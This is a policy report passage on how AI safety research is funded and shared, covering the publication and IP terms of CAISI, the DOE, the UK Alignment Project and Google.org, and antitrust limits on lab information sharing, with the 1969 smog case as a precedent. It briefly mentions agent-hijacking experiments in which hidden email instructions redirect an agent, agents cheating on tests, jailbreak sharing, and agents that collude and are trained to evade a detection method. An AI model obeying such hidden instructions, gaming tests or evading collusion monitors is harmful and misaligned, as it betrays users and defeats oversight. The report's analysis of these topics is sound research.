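CAISI publishes some of its work, especially its methods. In January 2025, it described experiments on agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads, such as an email. It had built a copy of an office software suite, filled it with thousands of realistic files generated by language models, and tested whether an agent using it would follow the attacker's instructions. It also released its improved testing code. It later described how AI agents try to cheat on standard tests. It has also published draft guidelines for making evaluations more valid and easier to reproduce.

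Findings about American companies' models are rarer. In late 2024, the institute and its British counterpart published reports on their joint tests of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. Since then, the companies have published some results themselves. NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* says CAISI helped the two developers find security problems in their systems, and that both then published blog posts about their improvements. Such posts cover problems the company has fixed and is willing to discuss.

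CAISI has been more open about Chinese models. It published a critical report on DeepSeek, and it said in its March presentation that Chinese models are much more vulnerable to agent hijacking than American ones. Confidentiality agreements may explain part of the difference, since CAISI can test publicly available Chinese models without making promises to their developers. But in its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the administration also specifically told CAISI to study Chinese models and publish the results where appropriate, so policy may explain as much of the difference as contracts do.

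CAISI's CRADAs with non-profits and universities allow more sharing. According to the March slide, these and similar agreements give CAISI access to private benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) and let it share improved versions. Partners include METR, the research organisation RAND and Carnegie Mellon University. These organisations don't have a frontier model to protect, which probably makes such terms easier to accept.

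A newer CRADA may reduce the need for secrecy during a test. NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (2026) announces research with OpenMined, a non-profit that makes open-source software for computing on data that its owner doesn't want to hand over. CAISI and OpenMined will study how to evaluate AI systems when the model, the data or the test questions have to stay confidential. With such software, a university could in principle run its own test on a developer's unreleased model without seeing the model's internal workings or showing the developer the questions. This would remove one reason for refusing access, but the two sides would still have to agree on who may publish the score.

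### The Genesis Mission's rules on ownership and secrecy

The Department of Energy (DOE), which oversees the US national laboratories, has been writing its own terms for AI partnerships. The White House's *Executive Order 14363* (2025) launched the Genesis Mission, a programme to speed up scientific discovery with AI. The order required the energy secretary to develop standard partnership agreements, including CRADAs, and to set clear policies on ownership, licensing, trade secrets and commercialisation. These policies were to cover innovations from AI-directed experiments.

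The programme isn't meant for AI safety research, but it involves several frontier developers, and its terms show what the government asks for when it pays. DOE's *Energy Department Announces Collaboration Agreements with 24 Organizations* lists Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI among the first partners. In 2026, the department invited applications for $293 million in funding, focusing on solutions ready for use rather than exploratory research (Climate Solutions Law, 2026).

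In July 2026, the department published draft contracts for that money, *Sample Other Transaction Agreements for DE-FOA-0003612* (DOE, 2026). These aren't CRADAs, so the government can pay recipients, and in one version it pays them as they reach agreed milestones. Each contract includes one of two sets of data terms, called "open" and "proprietary".

The open terms encourage recipients to publish their results but don't require it. The government, however, receives unlimited rights in all the data they deliver, including the right to distribute copies to the public, so it could publish results that a recipient preferred to withhold. This works only for data that the recipient has to deliver, so the list of deliverables matters as much as the licence.

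Under the proprietary terms, the government and its contractors may not share data that a company developed at its own expense with anyone else unless the company agrees, except with national laboratories and non-profit research institutions for confidential evaluation. The company can also protect certain data it produces during the project, including data about models, for a period the department sets. Fermilab's *FFDG Prime Contract* (2026), which contains matching terms for a national physics laboratory, limits this period to five years unless the department allows longer. When the period ends, the government gains unlimited rights to the data but has no duty to publish it.

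Temporary secrecy could suit research that a company would do only if it could keep the result to itself for a while. But a safety method for today's models may be obsolete after five years, so a safety funder using these terms would probably want a much shorter period.

The patent terms are almost the opposite of the consortium's. Recipients can keep their inventions, but must make any resulting products substantially in the United States unless they show that this isn't commercially feasible. If a recipient breaks this rule, the department can take over its rights to all inventions made under the contract. The government can also intervene if the owner isn't reasonably meeting health or safety needs, as it can under the CRADA statute.

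The sample contracts carry out only part of the president's instruction, because they apply to a single funding call. Their proprietary data terms also leave project partners to decide among themselves who owns the models, prompts and outputs they create, so they set no general rule for discoveries made by AI. The department's revised order on CRADAs, dated 5 August (DOE, 2026), sets rules for its laboratories' joint research and requires outside partners to contribute money, staff or other resources.

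The proprietary terms also restrict sharing with other countries. For two years after the contract ends, recipients need the department's approval before they give unpublished data or rights in their inventions to organisations under foreign control. The restriction would probably cover Britain's AI Security Institute, even if the data revealed a danger in models used in both countries. It doesn't apply to a free licence for the general public, such as an open-source release, so a company could release a safety method that way without the approval it would need to license the method to a single foreign government.

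## The UK Alignment Project and Google.org's open-licence conditions

Governments and companies can also pay outside researchers, who usually have less reason than a frontier developer to keep a safety result private. Several recent grant programmes pool money from governments, companies and charities, but their rules on ownership of the results differ. The UK's Alignment Project lets researchers keep the rights to their work. Google.org, Google's philanthropic arm, requires recipients to release their work to everyone within three months, though applicants can decline its money and seek a grant from its partners instead.

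### The Alignment Project's funders and grants

The AI Security Institute, a UK government body that tests and studies advanced AI, launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 with about £15 million. The project funds research on making AI systems behave as intended (alignment) and on limiting the harm if they don't (control). By February 2026 the fund had grown to £27 million, according to the institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*.

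The public funders include the institute's parent ministry, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), two British research agencies, and the Canadian and Australian AI safety institutes. Anthropic and Amazon Web Services backed the project from the start. OpenAI and Microsoft joined in February 2026, along with several charities and investors. OpenAI gave £5.6 million, about a fifth of the total, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*. The government didn't say how much Microsoft or Anthropic gave.

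Researchers at 466 institutions in 42 countries submitted more than 800 applications for the first round. The institute shortlisted 101 of them and funded 60. Grants typically ranged from £50,000 to £1 million and averaged about £450,000. The project can also give recipients cloud computing and advice from the institute's researchers.

Much of the work is basic research, which Arrow expected companies to underfund most. Economists at Yale and MIT are studying how rules and incentives could help keep AI systems under control. A team at Stanford is testing a training method that should give more predictable results. LawZero, AI researcher Yoshua Bengio's non-profit, is building a system in which one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them.

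### What the Alignment Project's terms secure

DSIT's *Grant Funding Agreement* is the standard contract for projects that the ministry funds, and the other funders may use different terms. Under this contract, the recipient owns what it produces, but the ministry gets a free, irrevocable, worldwide licence to use the material "for the purpose of supporting other projects". Use includes copying, publishing and selling the material, and licensing it to others.

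This gives the public some protection. If a university lost interest in a useful safety method or refused to share it, the ministry could publish the method or pass it to another research team without paying or asking again. But the ministry doesn't have to do either, and it can only share what it has received. Recipients must submit progress reports and a final report, but how much code or data they hand over depends on the deliverables agreed for each project.

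The contract doesn't define "other projects" either. Another alignment grant would clearly qualify. A company that wanted to build the method into a commercial product might too, since the licence covers products sold to anyone, but the company would have to persuade the ministry to share its rights.

Recipients do not have to publish or use an open licence, but the ministry lets them charge publishing costs to the grant. The institute scores applications partly on their plans for sharing findings, so a team that intended to keep everything private would probably score lower.

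Two clauses might discourage publication. The first bars recipients from disclosing the ministry's confidential information. This shouldn't usually affect their own results, but it may be hard to tell which information belongs to the ministry if the institute's researchers help with the work. The second lets the ministry stop payments, or demand its money back, if a recipient's employee brings the ministry into disrepute. It is presumably aimed at misconduct, but a cautious university might worry about it before publishing a finding that embarrassed the government.

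Applicants asked whether they would need approval to publish. In the AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025), officials answered that any restrictions would depend on the project and its funding source, and advised applicants to check before releasing results. Applicants also asked how the project would make its results accessible to the public. The officials cited the requirement that research be useful in practice but gave no specific measures.

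The terms are looser still for companies, which may be offered venture capital instead of a grant, with a private investor receiving a share of the company. *Call for alignment, control, & interp startup proposals*, a forum post inviting start-ups to apply, described investments from $100,000 to $2 million. UK subsidy law may partly explain the different treatment. DSIT's grants are for non-commercial research, and a business that has received more than £315,000 in certain small subsidies over three years may be ineligible.

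Venture capital can get a safety tool into wide use, because a start-up has a strong incentive to find customers and keep the product working. But investors want a return, which usually depends on competitors not being able to copy the product. The AI Security Institute warned that investment-backed projects might face extra limits on publishing commercial or sensitive information. In these cases, a publicly backed programme may produce a tool that other developers must pay to use.

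### Google.org's conditions

Google DeepMind's *Investing in multi-agent AI safety research* (June 2026) announced a call for proposals worth up to $10 million. Google DeepMind issued the call with Google.org, the charity Schmidt Sciences, the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), and the Cooperative AI Foundation, a charity that funds research on how AI systems interact. The call concerns risks that arise when many AI agents built by different organisations interact. Agents that each behave well alone might still collude or set off a chain of failures.

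The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World* offers grants of up to $300,000 for exploratory work and up to $1 million for larger projects, lasting one or two years. Companies can take part but can't lead a project. Reviewers consider whether a failure of markets, coordination or incentives makes businesses unlikely to solve the problem themselves. A funder that applied this test strictly would avoid paying for research that companies would do anyway.

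By default, recipients own their results. Schmidt Sciences, which manages the call, usually makes its awards as gifts and doesn't seek any ownership. Researchers who take Google.org's money have to accept much stricter terms, which the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Google Funding Conditions* lists. They must:

- release code and other inventions under the Apache 2.0 licence within three months of creating them
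- release other creative work, such as reports, under the CC BY 4.0 licence within the same period
- put any remaining intellectual property rights, including trade secrets, in the public domain
- make their data freely available online, subject to privacy law
- not apply for patents on anything they create with the money
- follow Google's AI Principles.

Both are open licences that allow even commercial use, as long as users credit the source. Apache 2.0 also licenses any patents the contributors hold on their code. Users lose that patent licence if they sue someone for patent infringement over the same software. This condition is far narrower than the "harm" condition in OpenAI's patent pledge.

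Google.org's conditions go further than the public-domain clause in NIST's consortium agreement because they set a three-month deadline for release. That is half as long as the embargo Google DeepMind reportedly applies to its own strategically sensitive papers. The conditions also cover data, so a team that found that a safeguard failed would have to release its test records. Researchers often have little incentive to write up such failures.

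Applicants can decline these conditions on the application form. They may then miss out on Google.org's money but can still receive a grant from Schmidt Sciences, ARIA or the Cooperative AI Foundation. The option probably attracts researchers whose universities insist on keeping patent rights. It also makes the most commercially valuable projects the most likely to avoid the open licence, since their owners have the most to lose by accepting it.

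### One software tool under both sets of terms

Suppose a university team builds a simulated online marketplace in which AI agents from different companies buy and sell goods. The tool includes a new method for detecting when agents secretly agree to keep prices high. The team builds on a software library that the university wrote years earlier and finishes the tool on 1 March 2027. The table compares what would happen if DSIT had funded the work under its standard contract and if Google.org had funded it.

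| Part of the project | DSIT's terms | Google.org's terms |
|---|---|---|
| Code for the marketplace | University owns it and may keep it private, and the ministry may copy, publish or sublicense it to support other projects | Anyone may use it under Apache 2.0 by 1 June 2027 |
| Detection method | University may apply for a patent, but the ministry keeps its licence | No patent application, and anyone may use it |
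| Records of the agents' conversations | University decides whether to release them, and the ministry may publish any it receives | Free online, subject to privacy law |
| Written report | University may publish it and charge the cost to the grant | CC BY 4.0 by 1 June 2027 |
| Older software library | Stays with the university, and the ministry gets no licence | Not covered, because the grant didn't pay for it |

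Under DSIT's terms, a frontier developer that wanted the detection method would have to negotiate with the university or ask the ministry for permission. The university might well give the tool away, as many academics do with their software, or it might sell a licence and spend the income on maintaining the tool. But it couldn't promise a buyer complete exclusivity, because the ministry could still share the method to support other projects.

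Under Google.org's terms, the developer could download the tool in June, improve the detection method and keep the improvements private, because Apache 2.0 doesn't require users to share their changes. Google could do the same. The university would gain recognition and citations but no licence income, and nobody would have to maintain the software after the grant ran out.

Under either set of terms, other researchers would have the new code but no working tool if the marketplace couldn't run without the older library. A funder can prevent this by asking, before it pays, whether the results will depend on anything the applicant isn't willing to share.

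Fast release also creates a security risk, because someone who wanted agents to collude could study the published detection method and train them to avoid it. DSIT's terms would allow the university to delay publication or share the method only with trusted researchers. Google.org's list includes no exception for results that are dangerous to publish. A team that expected to find serious weaknesses would therefore have a good reason to opt out, though Google.org doesn't require applicants to give one. A funder could instead make release the default and let researchers apply to withhold a specific result on security grounds.

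### Whether company money steers research

OpenAI wrote in *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* that its money did not influence the Alignment Project's existing selection process and only increased the number of vetted projects the fund could support.

The timing supports this, because the institute wrote its research priorities and took applications in the summer of 2025, months before OpenAI's involvement became public. It had planned to tell applicants the results in November, but announced the winners in February 2026, together with OpenAI's contribution. OpenAI could therefore hardly have shaped the questions applicants answered. If the extra money went to the next projects on the reviewers' list, OpenAI didn't affect the choice of projects either.

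The rules, however, would allow a funder to influence funding decisions. The AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* assigns the final assessment to a panel independent of the institute's researchers who had helped the applicants, but it also allows each funder to review and score applications by its own criteria. Anthropic and Amazon Web Services were already funders when the institute published this rule. There is no public record of whether either company scored any applications or whether its scores changed a decision. The institute could settle the question by publishing which funders reviewed applications and which projects each one paid for.

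The project also has close ties outside industry. Bengio sits on its advisory board, and LawZero was among the first recipients. The advisers' role is to guide the fund's direction, while expert reviewers and a separate board assessed the full proposals, so this overlap doesn't show that Bengio influenced the award. The institute also said it would consider conflicts of interest from the first stage of review. Alignment is still a small field, so a fund that excluded everyone with connections to a possible recipient would struggle to find expert advisers.

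A company can also affect research by helping to decide which questions receive money, even if it favours no individual applicant. This influence is open in the multi-agent call, whose organisers name three papers that inspired it, all from organisations behind the call. One is Google DeepMind's own work on safety in networks of agents. One of the call's four priority areas is infrastructure that lets agents prove their identity, build a reputation and make commitments to each other. This would make agents safer, but it would also help companies sell them.

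The subject may still be a reasonable choice. Delaney and colleagues found no Google DeepMind papers on multi-agent safety in their count, so the company is paying for work that its own researchers had apparently neglected.

OpenAI justifies its funding by arguing that frontier developers are best placed to do research that requires large amounts of computing power and access to the newest models, while outsiders can contribute theoretical and exploratory ideas. This division of labour is sensible for finding new methods but less helpful for checking what companies claim about their own models, which requires that same access. None of the three projects that the institute highlighted in February audits a company's product. However, the institute tests companies' models itself, so the government doesn't depend on these grants for such checks.

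Researchers may also censor themselves. A scientist who hopes for another grant from a company, or needs its permission to study its models, has a reason not to antagonise it, even if nobody asks for favourable results. This is hard to detect because the affected studies would never be proposed. Pooling the money weakens the pressure because no single company can end a researcher's funding. OpenAI provides about a fifth of the Alignment Project's money, which is a significant share but not enough to control the fund.

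Neither programme funds lobbying. The multi-agent call also excludes research that focuses on advocating specific policies or laws, while the Alignment Project accepts policy studies that fit its priorities. DSIT lets recipients use grant money to give evidence to Parliament or respond to relevant government consultations.

### The AI Safety Fund

Companies have more control over the AI Safety Fund, a pool of more than $10 million for independent research, which dates from October 2023. The Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund* lists Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI as contributors, along with Schmidt Sciences, two other charitable foundations and the philanthropist Jaan Tallinn. The four companies founded the Forum, an industry body that also runs an agreement for its members to share information about risks.

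The Meridian Institute, a separate non-profit, administered the fund at first. In June 2025, Meridian announced that it was closing, and the Forum has managed the fund directly since then. Companies whose models the research may study therefore now finance the organisation that awards the grants. This arrangement is more sensitive than it would be for a fund that paid only for theory, because the fund supports independent tests of frontier models' abilities. Some of the fund's money comes from the charities rather than the industry, but unlike the Alignment Project, the fund has no government among its listed backers.

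This doesn't prove that the Forum favours its members. Its staff know which technical problems are urgent, and a small organisation can move faster than a coalition of governments. But an independent administrator gave outsiders a reason to trust the choices without examining each one. The Forum could restore some of that trust by publishing its reviewers' names and conflicts of interest, and the terms on which recipients may publish. Its overview of the fund includes no rules on ownership or publication.

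The fund has made two rounds of grants, and the Forum announced new recipients in December 2025. It plans to spend the remaining money on narrowly defined projects that address urgent obstacles in safety and security. That may be a good use of a small sum, but it leaves less room for researchers to propose questions that the Forum hasn't thought of.

### The second round that officials promised

When the UK government announced the first Alignment Project grants in February 2026, it said that a second round would open that summer. The AI Security Institute repeated the plan in *Our priority research areas* on the project's website. By mid-August, however, the institute had stated in *The Alignment Project* that a similar programme was unlikely in 2026. It expected to offer other academic grants instead, but gave no reason in its notice for the change.

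The AI Security Institute's *Grants* describes two smaller programmes that came before the Alignment Project. The Challenge Fund opened in March 2025 and offered £50,000 to £200,000 per project, and an earlier programme funded 20 projects on risks to society and infrastructure. These grants can pay for a focused study, but the Challenge Fund's largest is a fifth of the Alignment Project's usual maximum.

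Uncertainty about future rounds affects what researchers can do with a grant. The institute recommended four to six months for projects it funded directly and up to two years for others. Universities can't easily hire researchers for a few months, and scientists from other fields may not switch to alignment without some prospect of further funding. Unreliable public funding may also make researchers more dependent on companies that can offer steadier support.

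The delay occurred even though the institute itself had substantial public funding. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reported in May that the institute had £360 million in government backing, compared with about $10 million that year for CAISI, its American counterpart. OpenAI's £5.6 million is less than 2% of the £360 million.

### The commitments of October 2026

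In October 2026, companies promised British researchers far more support than before, but mostly as computing power and access to models rather than money. On 14 October, the American chipmaker NVIDIA announced computing worth $250 million over five years for research on the safety and security of AI agents. That averages $50 million a year, more than the whole first round of the Alignment Project, which was worth about $36 million at the exchange rate OpenAI used for its own contribution.

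Most of the computing will go to the wider British safety research community. The rest will support Imperial College London and two new public laboratories, BOLD (led by the University of Oxford) and SOFAIR (led by University College London). UKRI, the UK's main public research funder, is giving each laboratory about £8 million in initial funding, which, unlike the donated computing, can pay salaries.

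British cloud companies that work with NVIDIA will provide the computing. EconoTimes' *NVIDIA Commits $250 Million in Compute for U.K. AI Safety Research* (2026) reports that the companies and terms were still undecided the day after the announcement. The terms will matter as much as the total amount of computing, because they could determine who chooses the projects and whether users must publish their results. NVIDIA benefits if researchers build their tools around its chips, though that may not influence what they find about AI agents.

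Ten days later, the government announced a National AI Biosecurity Initiative with £165 million of public money, as reported in WAM's *UK to invest £100 mn in 'world first' AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026). It will spend £100 million on creating an AI Biosecurity Lab, an independent non-profit, and the remaining £65 million on tracking dangerous pathogens and developing treatments and other defences against them.

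OpenAI and Anthropic will support the laboratory with up to £200 million in resources. According to the government's description, reprinted in The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Great Britain*, OpenAI promises £100 million in computing and model credits, plus access to its most capable relevant models. Anthropic promises up to £100 million in credits, access and technical support. Google DeepMind makes a much weaker commitment to collaborate on research and "look to provide" access to its models.

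The laboratory will first work on detecting biological threats earlier and developing vaccines and treatments faster. Most of this research uses AI to make people safer, and only some of it may help prevent AI systems from causing harm. The £200 million therefore shouldn't count as safety research funding in the same sense as an Alignment Project grant.

Credits also give a donor more influence than the same amount of cash. The laboratory can spend OpenAI's credits only on OpenAI's models, so it may design its tools around them and find it expensive to switch later. The donor sets the price of its credits and probably spends much less than their face value to provide them. On the other hand, the laboratory may need models that public money could not buy, since companies restrict access to their most capable systems for biology.

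People also move between government and industry. Matt Clifford, who praised the new laboratory on behalf of Anthropic, where he leads international affairs, was previously the Prime Minister's AI adviser (Reid, 2026, *UK vows 100 mn euros for biosecurity lab*). People who have worked on both sides can make a partnership easier to negotiate, but their ties also give the public more reason to want its terms in writing, including who may publish a finding that reflects badly on a donor's model.

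The same announcement included another £120 million for the AI Security Institute. According to EconoTimes' *UK Directs £415 Million in Listed AI Funding to Security Programs* (2026), this money is for testing AI systems, research and technical standards. It is more than four times the Alignment Project's first round, and the institute can spend it without relying on any one company's products.

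## Sharing between competitors: the Frontier Model Forum and the 1969 smog case

Frontier developers can also share safety results with one another without publishing them. The Frontier Model Forum, the industry body that manages the AI Safety Fund, runs the main arrangement for this. Sharing can spread a safety method quickly, but the companies are competitors, and they may all find it cheaper to agree to do less. In 1969, the US government accused American carmakers of making such an agreement about equipment to reduce smog.

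### What Forum members share

In March 2025, all of the Forum's members signed a voluntary agreement to share information about dangers specific to the most advanced models. The members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* lists three kinds of information:

- weaknesses in models, such as jailbreaks (ways around a model's safeguards) or corrupted training data
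- threats, such as who is trying to break into or manipulate a model, and how
- "capabilities of concern", such as a model's ability to help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, or to act autonomously.

Members of the Frontier Model Forum may use the information they receive only for safety and security. The Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) sets out nine permitted uses, including improving safeguards, testing safety, planning for incidents and doing safety research. This limit may be hard to enforce, because a method that makes a model safer can also make it a better product.

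The Forum has described the results only in general terms. In February 2026, its *Progress Update* reported that members had exchanged security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. They had also used the agreement to develop guidance and test data on biology and cybersecurity requests that could serve a harmless or harmful purpose. In May, the Forum added that the sharing had led to concrete improvements at member companies, but it gave no examples and didn't disclose how much each company contributed. The Forum doesn't appear to have published the agreement itself.

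Some of the sharing may also serve the companies' commercial interests. *Frontier Model Forum*, a blog post that cites Bloomberg, reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google began using the Forum in April 2026 to exchange ways of detecting Chinese companies that copy their models by training on the models' answers. The Forum's director, Chris Meserole, told Congress that such copies can lack the original's safeguards (*Testimony of Chris Meserole*, 2026). That is a security concern, but preventing copying also protects the companies' sales.

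### Sharing with members is not publication

As of May 2026, the Forum had tested the sharing only among its members. It planned to include other frontier developers and to explore sharing with governments. It also wanted to distribute some tools it considered too sensitive to release publicly.

The agreement makes safety knowledge resemble the satellite network described earlier, because members can exclude everyone else. If Anthropic discovers a jailbreak that works on most language models and reports it through the Forum, the other five members can block it without criminals reading about it. But xAI and smaller developers remain vulnerable, and university researchers who might find a more general solution don't learn about the problem.

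Sharing a discovery within the Forum is easier for the company that made it to accept than publishing it. The company avoids bad publicity, and it can probably still claim a trade secret if the other members keep the information confidential. The risk for everyone else is that the six companies will share results only with each other, even when the results would be safe to publish.

### Why antitrust law matters

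Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute on agreements between competitors, bans those that restrain trade. Felstead (2025) explains in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that courts automatically condemn some kinds of agreement, such as those to fix prices or limit output. They judge most others by the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits for competition against the harm.

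Courts usually judge joint research under the rule of reason, and the National Cooperative Research and Production Act requires them to do so for qualifying research ventures. The act can also limit damages to the actual loss instead of the usual three times that amount, but it doesn't protect agreements to restrict output.

Companies that cooperate can face antitrust suits from state attorneys general and private parties as well as from the two federal antitrust agencies, the Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, argues that fear of these suits can discourage even lawful cooperation, and suggests it may be why OpenAI and Anthropic tested only each other's public models in 2025. This explanation is speculative, since neither company needed a legal reason to keep an unreleased model from a competitor.

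Cooperation between competitors warrants legal suspicion because it can remove the pressure to improve safety. A carmaker or AI developer that invents a better safeguard can win customers with it, and regulators may ask why its competitors don't have one. If all the companies agree to hold the safeguard back, none of them loses business, and the public bears the risk. Clubic's *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir* reports that the European Commission fined carmakers about $1 billion after they worked together on cleaner exhausts and then agreed not to do better than the law required. It also reports the view of Roger Alford, a former Justice Department antitrust official, that AI developers could face accusations of manipulating quality if they agreed not to deploy safety measures.

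### The smog case

By the early 1950s, scientists had identified cars as a major source of smog. Under public pressure, American carmakers set up a joint research programme and, on 1 July 1955, signed an agreement to share their pollution-control patents royalty-free. A federal court in California later described the terms in *In re Multidistrict Vehicle Air Pollution* (1973). The companies promised to exchange all their technical data on these devices. Through a committee working under the agreement, they also agreed not to publish development data or offer a finished device to the public unless all of them consented.

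In January 1969, the Justice Department sued General Motors, Ford, Chrysler, American Motors and their trade association. It alleged that they had conspired to eliminate competition in developing and installing pollution controls, and in buying patents on those controls from outsiders.

Time described the main example, a "blow-by" device that General Motors invented. It fed unburned petrol fumes back into the engine and cost the buyer only $5 to $10. Every new car had one from the 1963 models onwards, but the government alleged that the carmakers could have installed it a year earlier but agreed among themselves to wait.

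The government never had to prove this because the case was settled. A grand jury had investigated for 18 months without indicting anyone, and after eight months of negotiation the two sides agreed on a consent decree, a settlement that a court enforces as an order. According to the court's opinion in *United States v. Automobile Manufacturers Ass'n* (1969), several states and cities wanted the companies to admit liability, which would have helped them claim damages. The companies refused to settle on those terms, and the court approved the decree without an admission. The Supreme Court affirmed the judgment in 1970.

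The carmakers argued in their defence that they would have met more frustration and failure working separately. The judge in the 1973 case called the results of their cooperation "less than spectacular", but dismissed more than 30 follow-on lawsuits. Most came from states and cities, and many sought to make the companies fit pollution controls to cars they had already sold. The judge was willing to assume that the companies had agreed on some delay, but held that a court can use antitrust law only to restore competition, not to clean the air. So even a successful antitrust case may stop companies from colluding without repairing the harm or making them develop anything.

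### What the decree prohibited

The 1969 decree barred the companies and their association from sharing confidential information about emission controls and from presenting a united front to regulators, according to the summary in ELR's *United States v. Motor Vehicle Mfrs. Ass'n of the United States* (1981). This blocked useful exchanges of technology along with harmful ones.

A revised version, the *Modified Final Judgment* (1982), distinguished more carefully between agreements to delay pollution controls or limit their development, which it banned, and lawful joint research, which it expressly allowed. With some exceptions, a company that agreed with another manufacturer to restrict publicity about its research had to send the Justice Department a copy of the agreement.

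The 1982 version also required each carmaker to give anyone who asked a royalty-free licence to the older patents it had shared under the 1955 agreement. The trade association had to give the Environmental Protection Agency dozens of technical reports that the companies had prepared or exchanged in the two years before the first decree. The revised judgment expired after five years.

The Forum's agreement resembles the legal part of the carmakers' agreement, the exchange of technical information. In the 1973 case, the court noted that sharing patents was not unlawful in itself. It is unclear whether the Forum has anything like the carmakers' rule on publication. Its public summaries explain how members may use what they receive, but not whether a company needs the others' consent to publish a weakness it reported itself. The Forum says its arrangements comply with antitrust law, and it has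 a policy against lobbying, which makes members less likely to take a joint position before regulators. Outsiders could check the terms that remain unclear if the agreement were published.

### Crash data from self-driving cars

Even if antitrust law posed no risk, companies might not share more. For *"My Precious Crash Data"* (2025), Sandhaus, Hwang and colleagues interviewed 12 employees of self-driving car companies who worked with records of crashes and near-crashes. Companies rarely share these records, although sharing them could help every manufacturer make safer cars.

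The interviews pointed to two obstacles. The datasets are expensive to produce and contain much of what a company has learned about making its cars safe, so sharing them was political even between teams at the same company. The employees also saw safety knowledge as a competitive advantage rather than as something that belonged to the public. Sandhaus and colleagues recommend working out which safety knowledge should be public and helping companies with the cost of preparing data.

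Twelve interviews can't show how common these attitudes are, and employees may not know why their managers withhold data. But neither obstacle to sharing is a legal one, so an antitrust exemption wouldn't remove it. Jailbreaks may be easier to share than crash records, since a single example can be useful without revealing how an AI developer trains its models.

### Guidance, advance clearance or an exemption

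The dispute over AI and antitrust became prominent in September 2026, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to slow down. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX also develops frontier AI, supported the call the same day, according to Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*. The law firm warns that a court could treat an agreement to slow development as an agreement to restrict output. Amodei asked the government for "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". OpenAI's top lobbyist, Chris Lehane, saw no need for a waiver just to talk about safety, according to The Indian Express's *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*.

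The most modest proposal is official guidance on what the agencies consider lawful. The two agencies withdrew their general guidelines on cooperation between competitors in December 2024. *The "Safety" Cartel*, in the newsletter aicentral, reports that they began consulting on a replacement in February 2026 and that comments closed in May. A possible model for AI is their 2014 statement on cybersecurity, which reassured companies that they could share technical information about attacks and defences. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* notes that the statement didn't cover coordination on matters such as release dates. Guidance doesn't bind private parties or states, though it may persuade a court.

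A second option is advance clearance. A company can describe a planned project to the Justice Department and ask for a business review letter, which states whether the department intends to challenge the project. The department relaunched this programme on 8 July 2026, but on 5 August it withdrew a letter it had issued to Institutional Shareholder Services in 1987. Lent and Schwartz (2026), in *DOJ Revives Business Review Letters, Then Withdraws One*, say the two decisions together show both the value and the limits of such letters.

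Congress could also create an exemption, and Felstead suggests two ways. Congress could extend the joint-research act to cover limits on output that demonstrably reduce a risk, under a transparent process with a time limit and a right of review. Or it could copy the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, under which exchanging information about cyber threats and defences doesn't violate antitrust law.

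### The case against an exemption

Most of the resistance is to letting companies coordinate how fast they develop AI. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that seek an exemption while also lobbying for regulation, because regulation can keep new competitors out. Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the smaller AI company Cohere, raised a similar objection. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) dismisses the request for an exemption as a ruse.

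Other critics think an exemption is unnecessary. Jonathan Kanter, who led the Justice Department's antitrust division under President Biden, argued that the law doesn't prohibit legitimate cooperation on safety. In November, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) presented the views of a group of antitrust experts. Most opposed an exemption, but many wanted guidance. One warned that industries have often used safety as an excuse for anticompetitive standards.

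These critics have a stronger case about sharing information than about slowing development. One of the Chamber's experts pointed out that courts may not be allowed to weigh safety against lost competition, citing a Supreme Court case in which engineers failed to defend a ban on competitive bidding as a safety measure. An agreed slowdown could therefore be illegal even if it made everyone safer. Companies also have reason to worry about private lawsuits. One filed in the third quarter of 2026 accuses leading AI developers of coordinating to slow progress, according to Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026).

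Felstead notes that developers don't violate antitrust law by pausing when a law requires them to. Legislators who wanted a slowdown could therefore order one themselves, instead of granting an antitrust exemption that lets companies negotiate the terms.

### What authorities did in 2026

American officials offered companies meetings and advice in 2026, but no exemption from antitrust law. Stanley Woodward, head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, invited AI developers to bring specific concerns to the department. The department was reportedly considering new guidance, but in mid-November the Chamber's experts were still discussing such guidance as something the agencies might provide.

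The EU appears to have done less on this question. Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk* reported that the EU's top antitrust enforcer spoke in September about the need to regulate AI companies, but the Commission doesn't appear to have issued an exemption or guidance specific to AI safety. A 2023 regulation already exempts many joint research agreements from EU competition law.

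### Would the proposals have allowed the carmakers' agreement?

The smog case is a simple test of these proposals. A good rule would have let the carmakers share technology but barred them from agreeing to delay it.

| Proposal | Sharing data and patents | Agreeing to delay a device |
|---|---|---|
| Guidance like the 2014 cybersecurity statement | Probably allowed | Not allowed |
| Advance clearance | Probably allowed | Not allowed if the companies disclosed the plan |
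| Wider joint-research act | Allowed if it did more good than harm to competition | Allowed only if the new wording was loose |
| Exemption for sharing safety information | Allowed | Not allowed, but easier to achieve without an agreement |
| Broad exemption for cooperation on safety | Allowed | Probably allowed |

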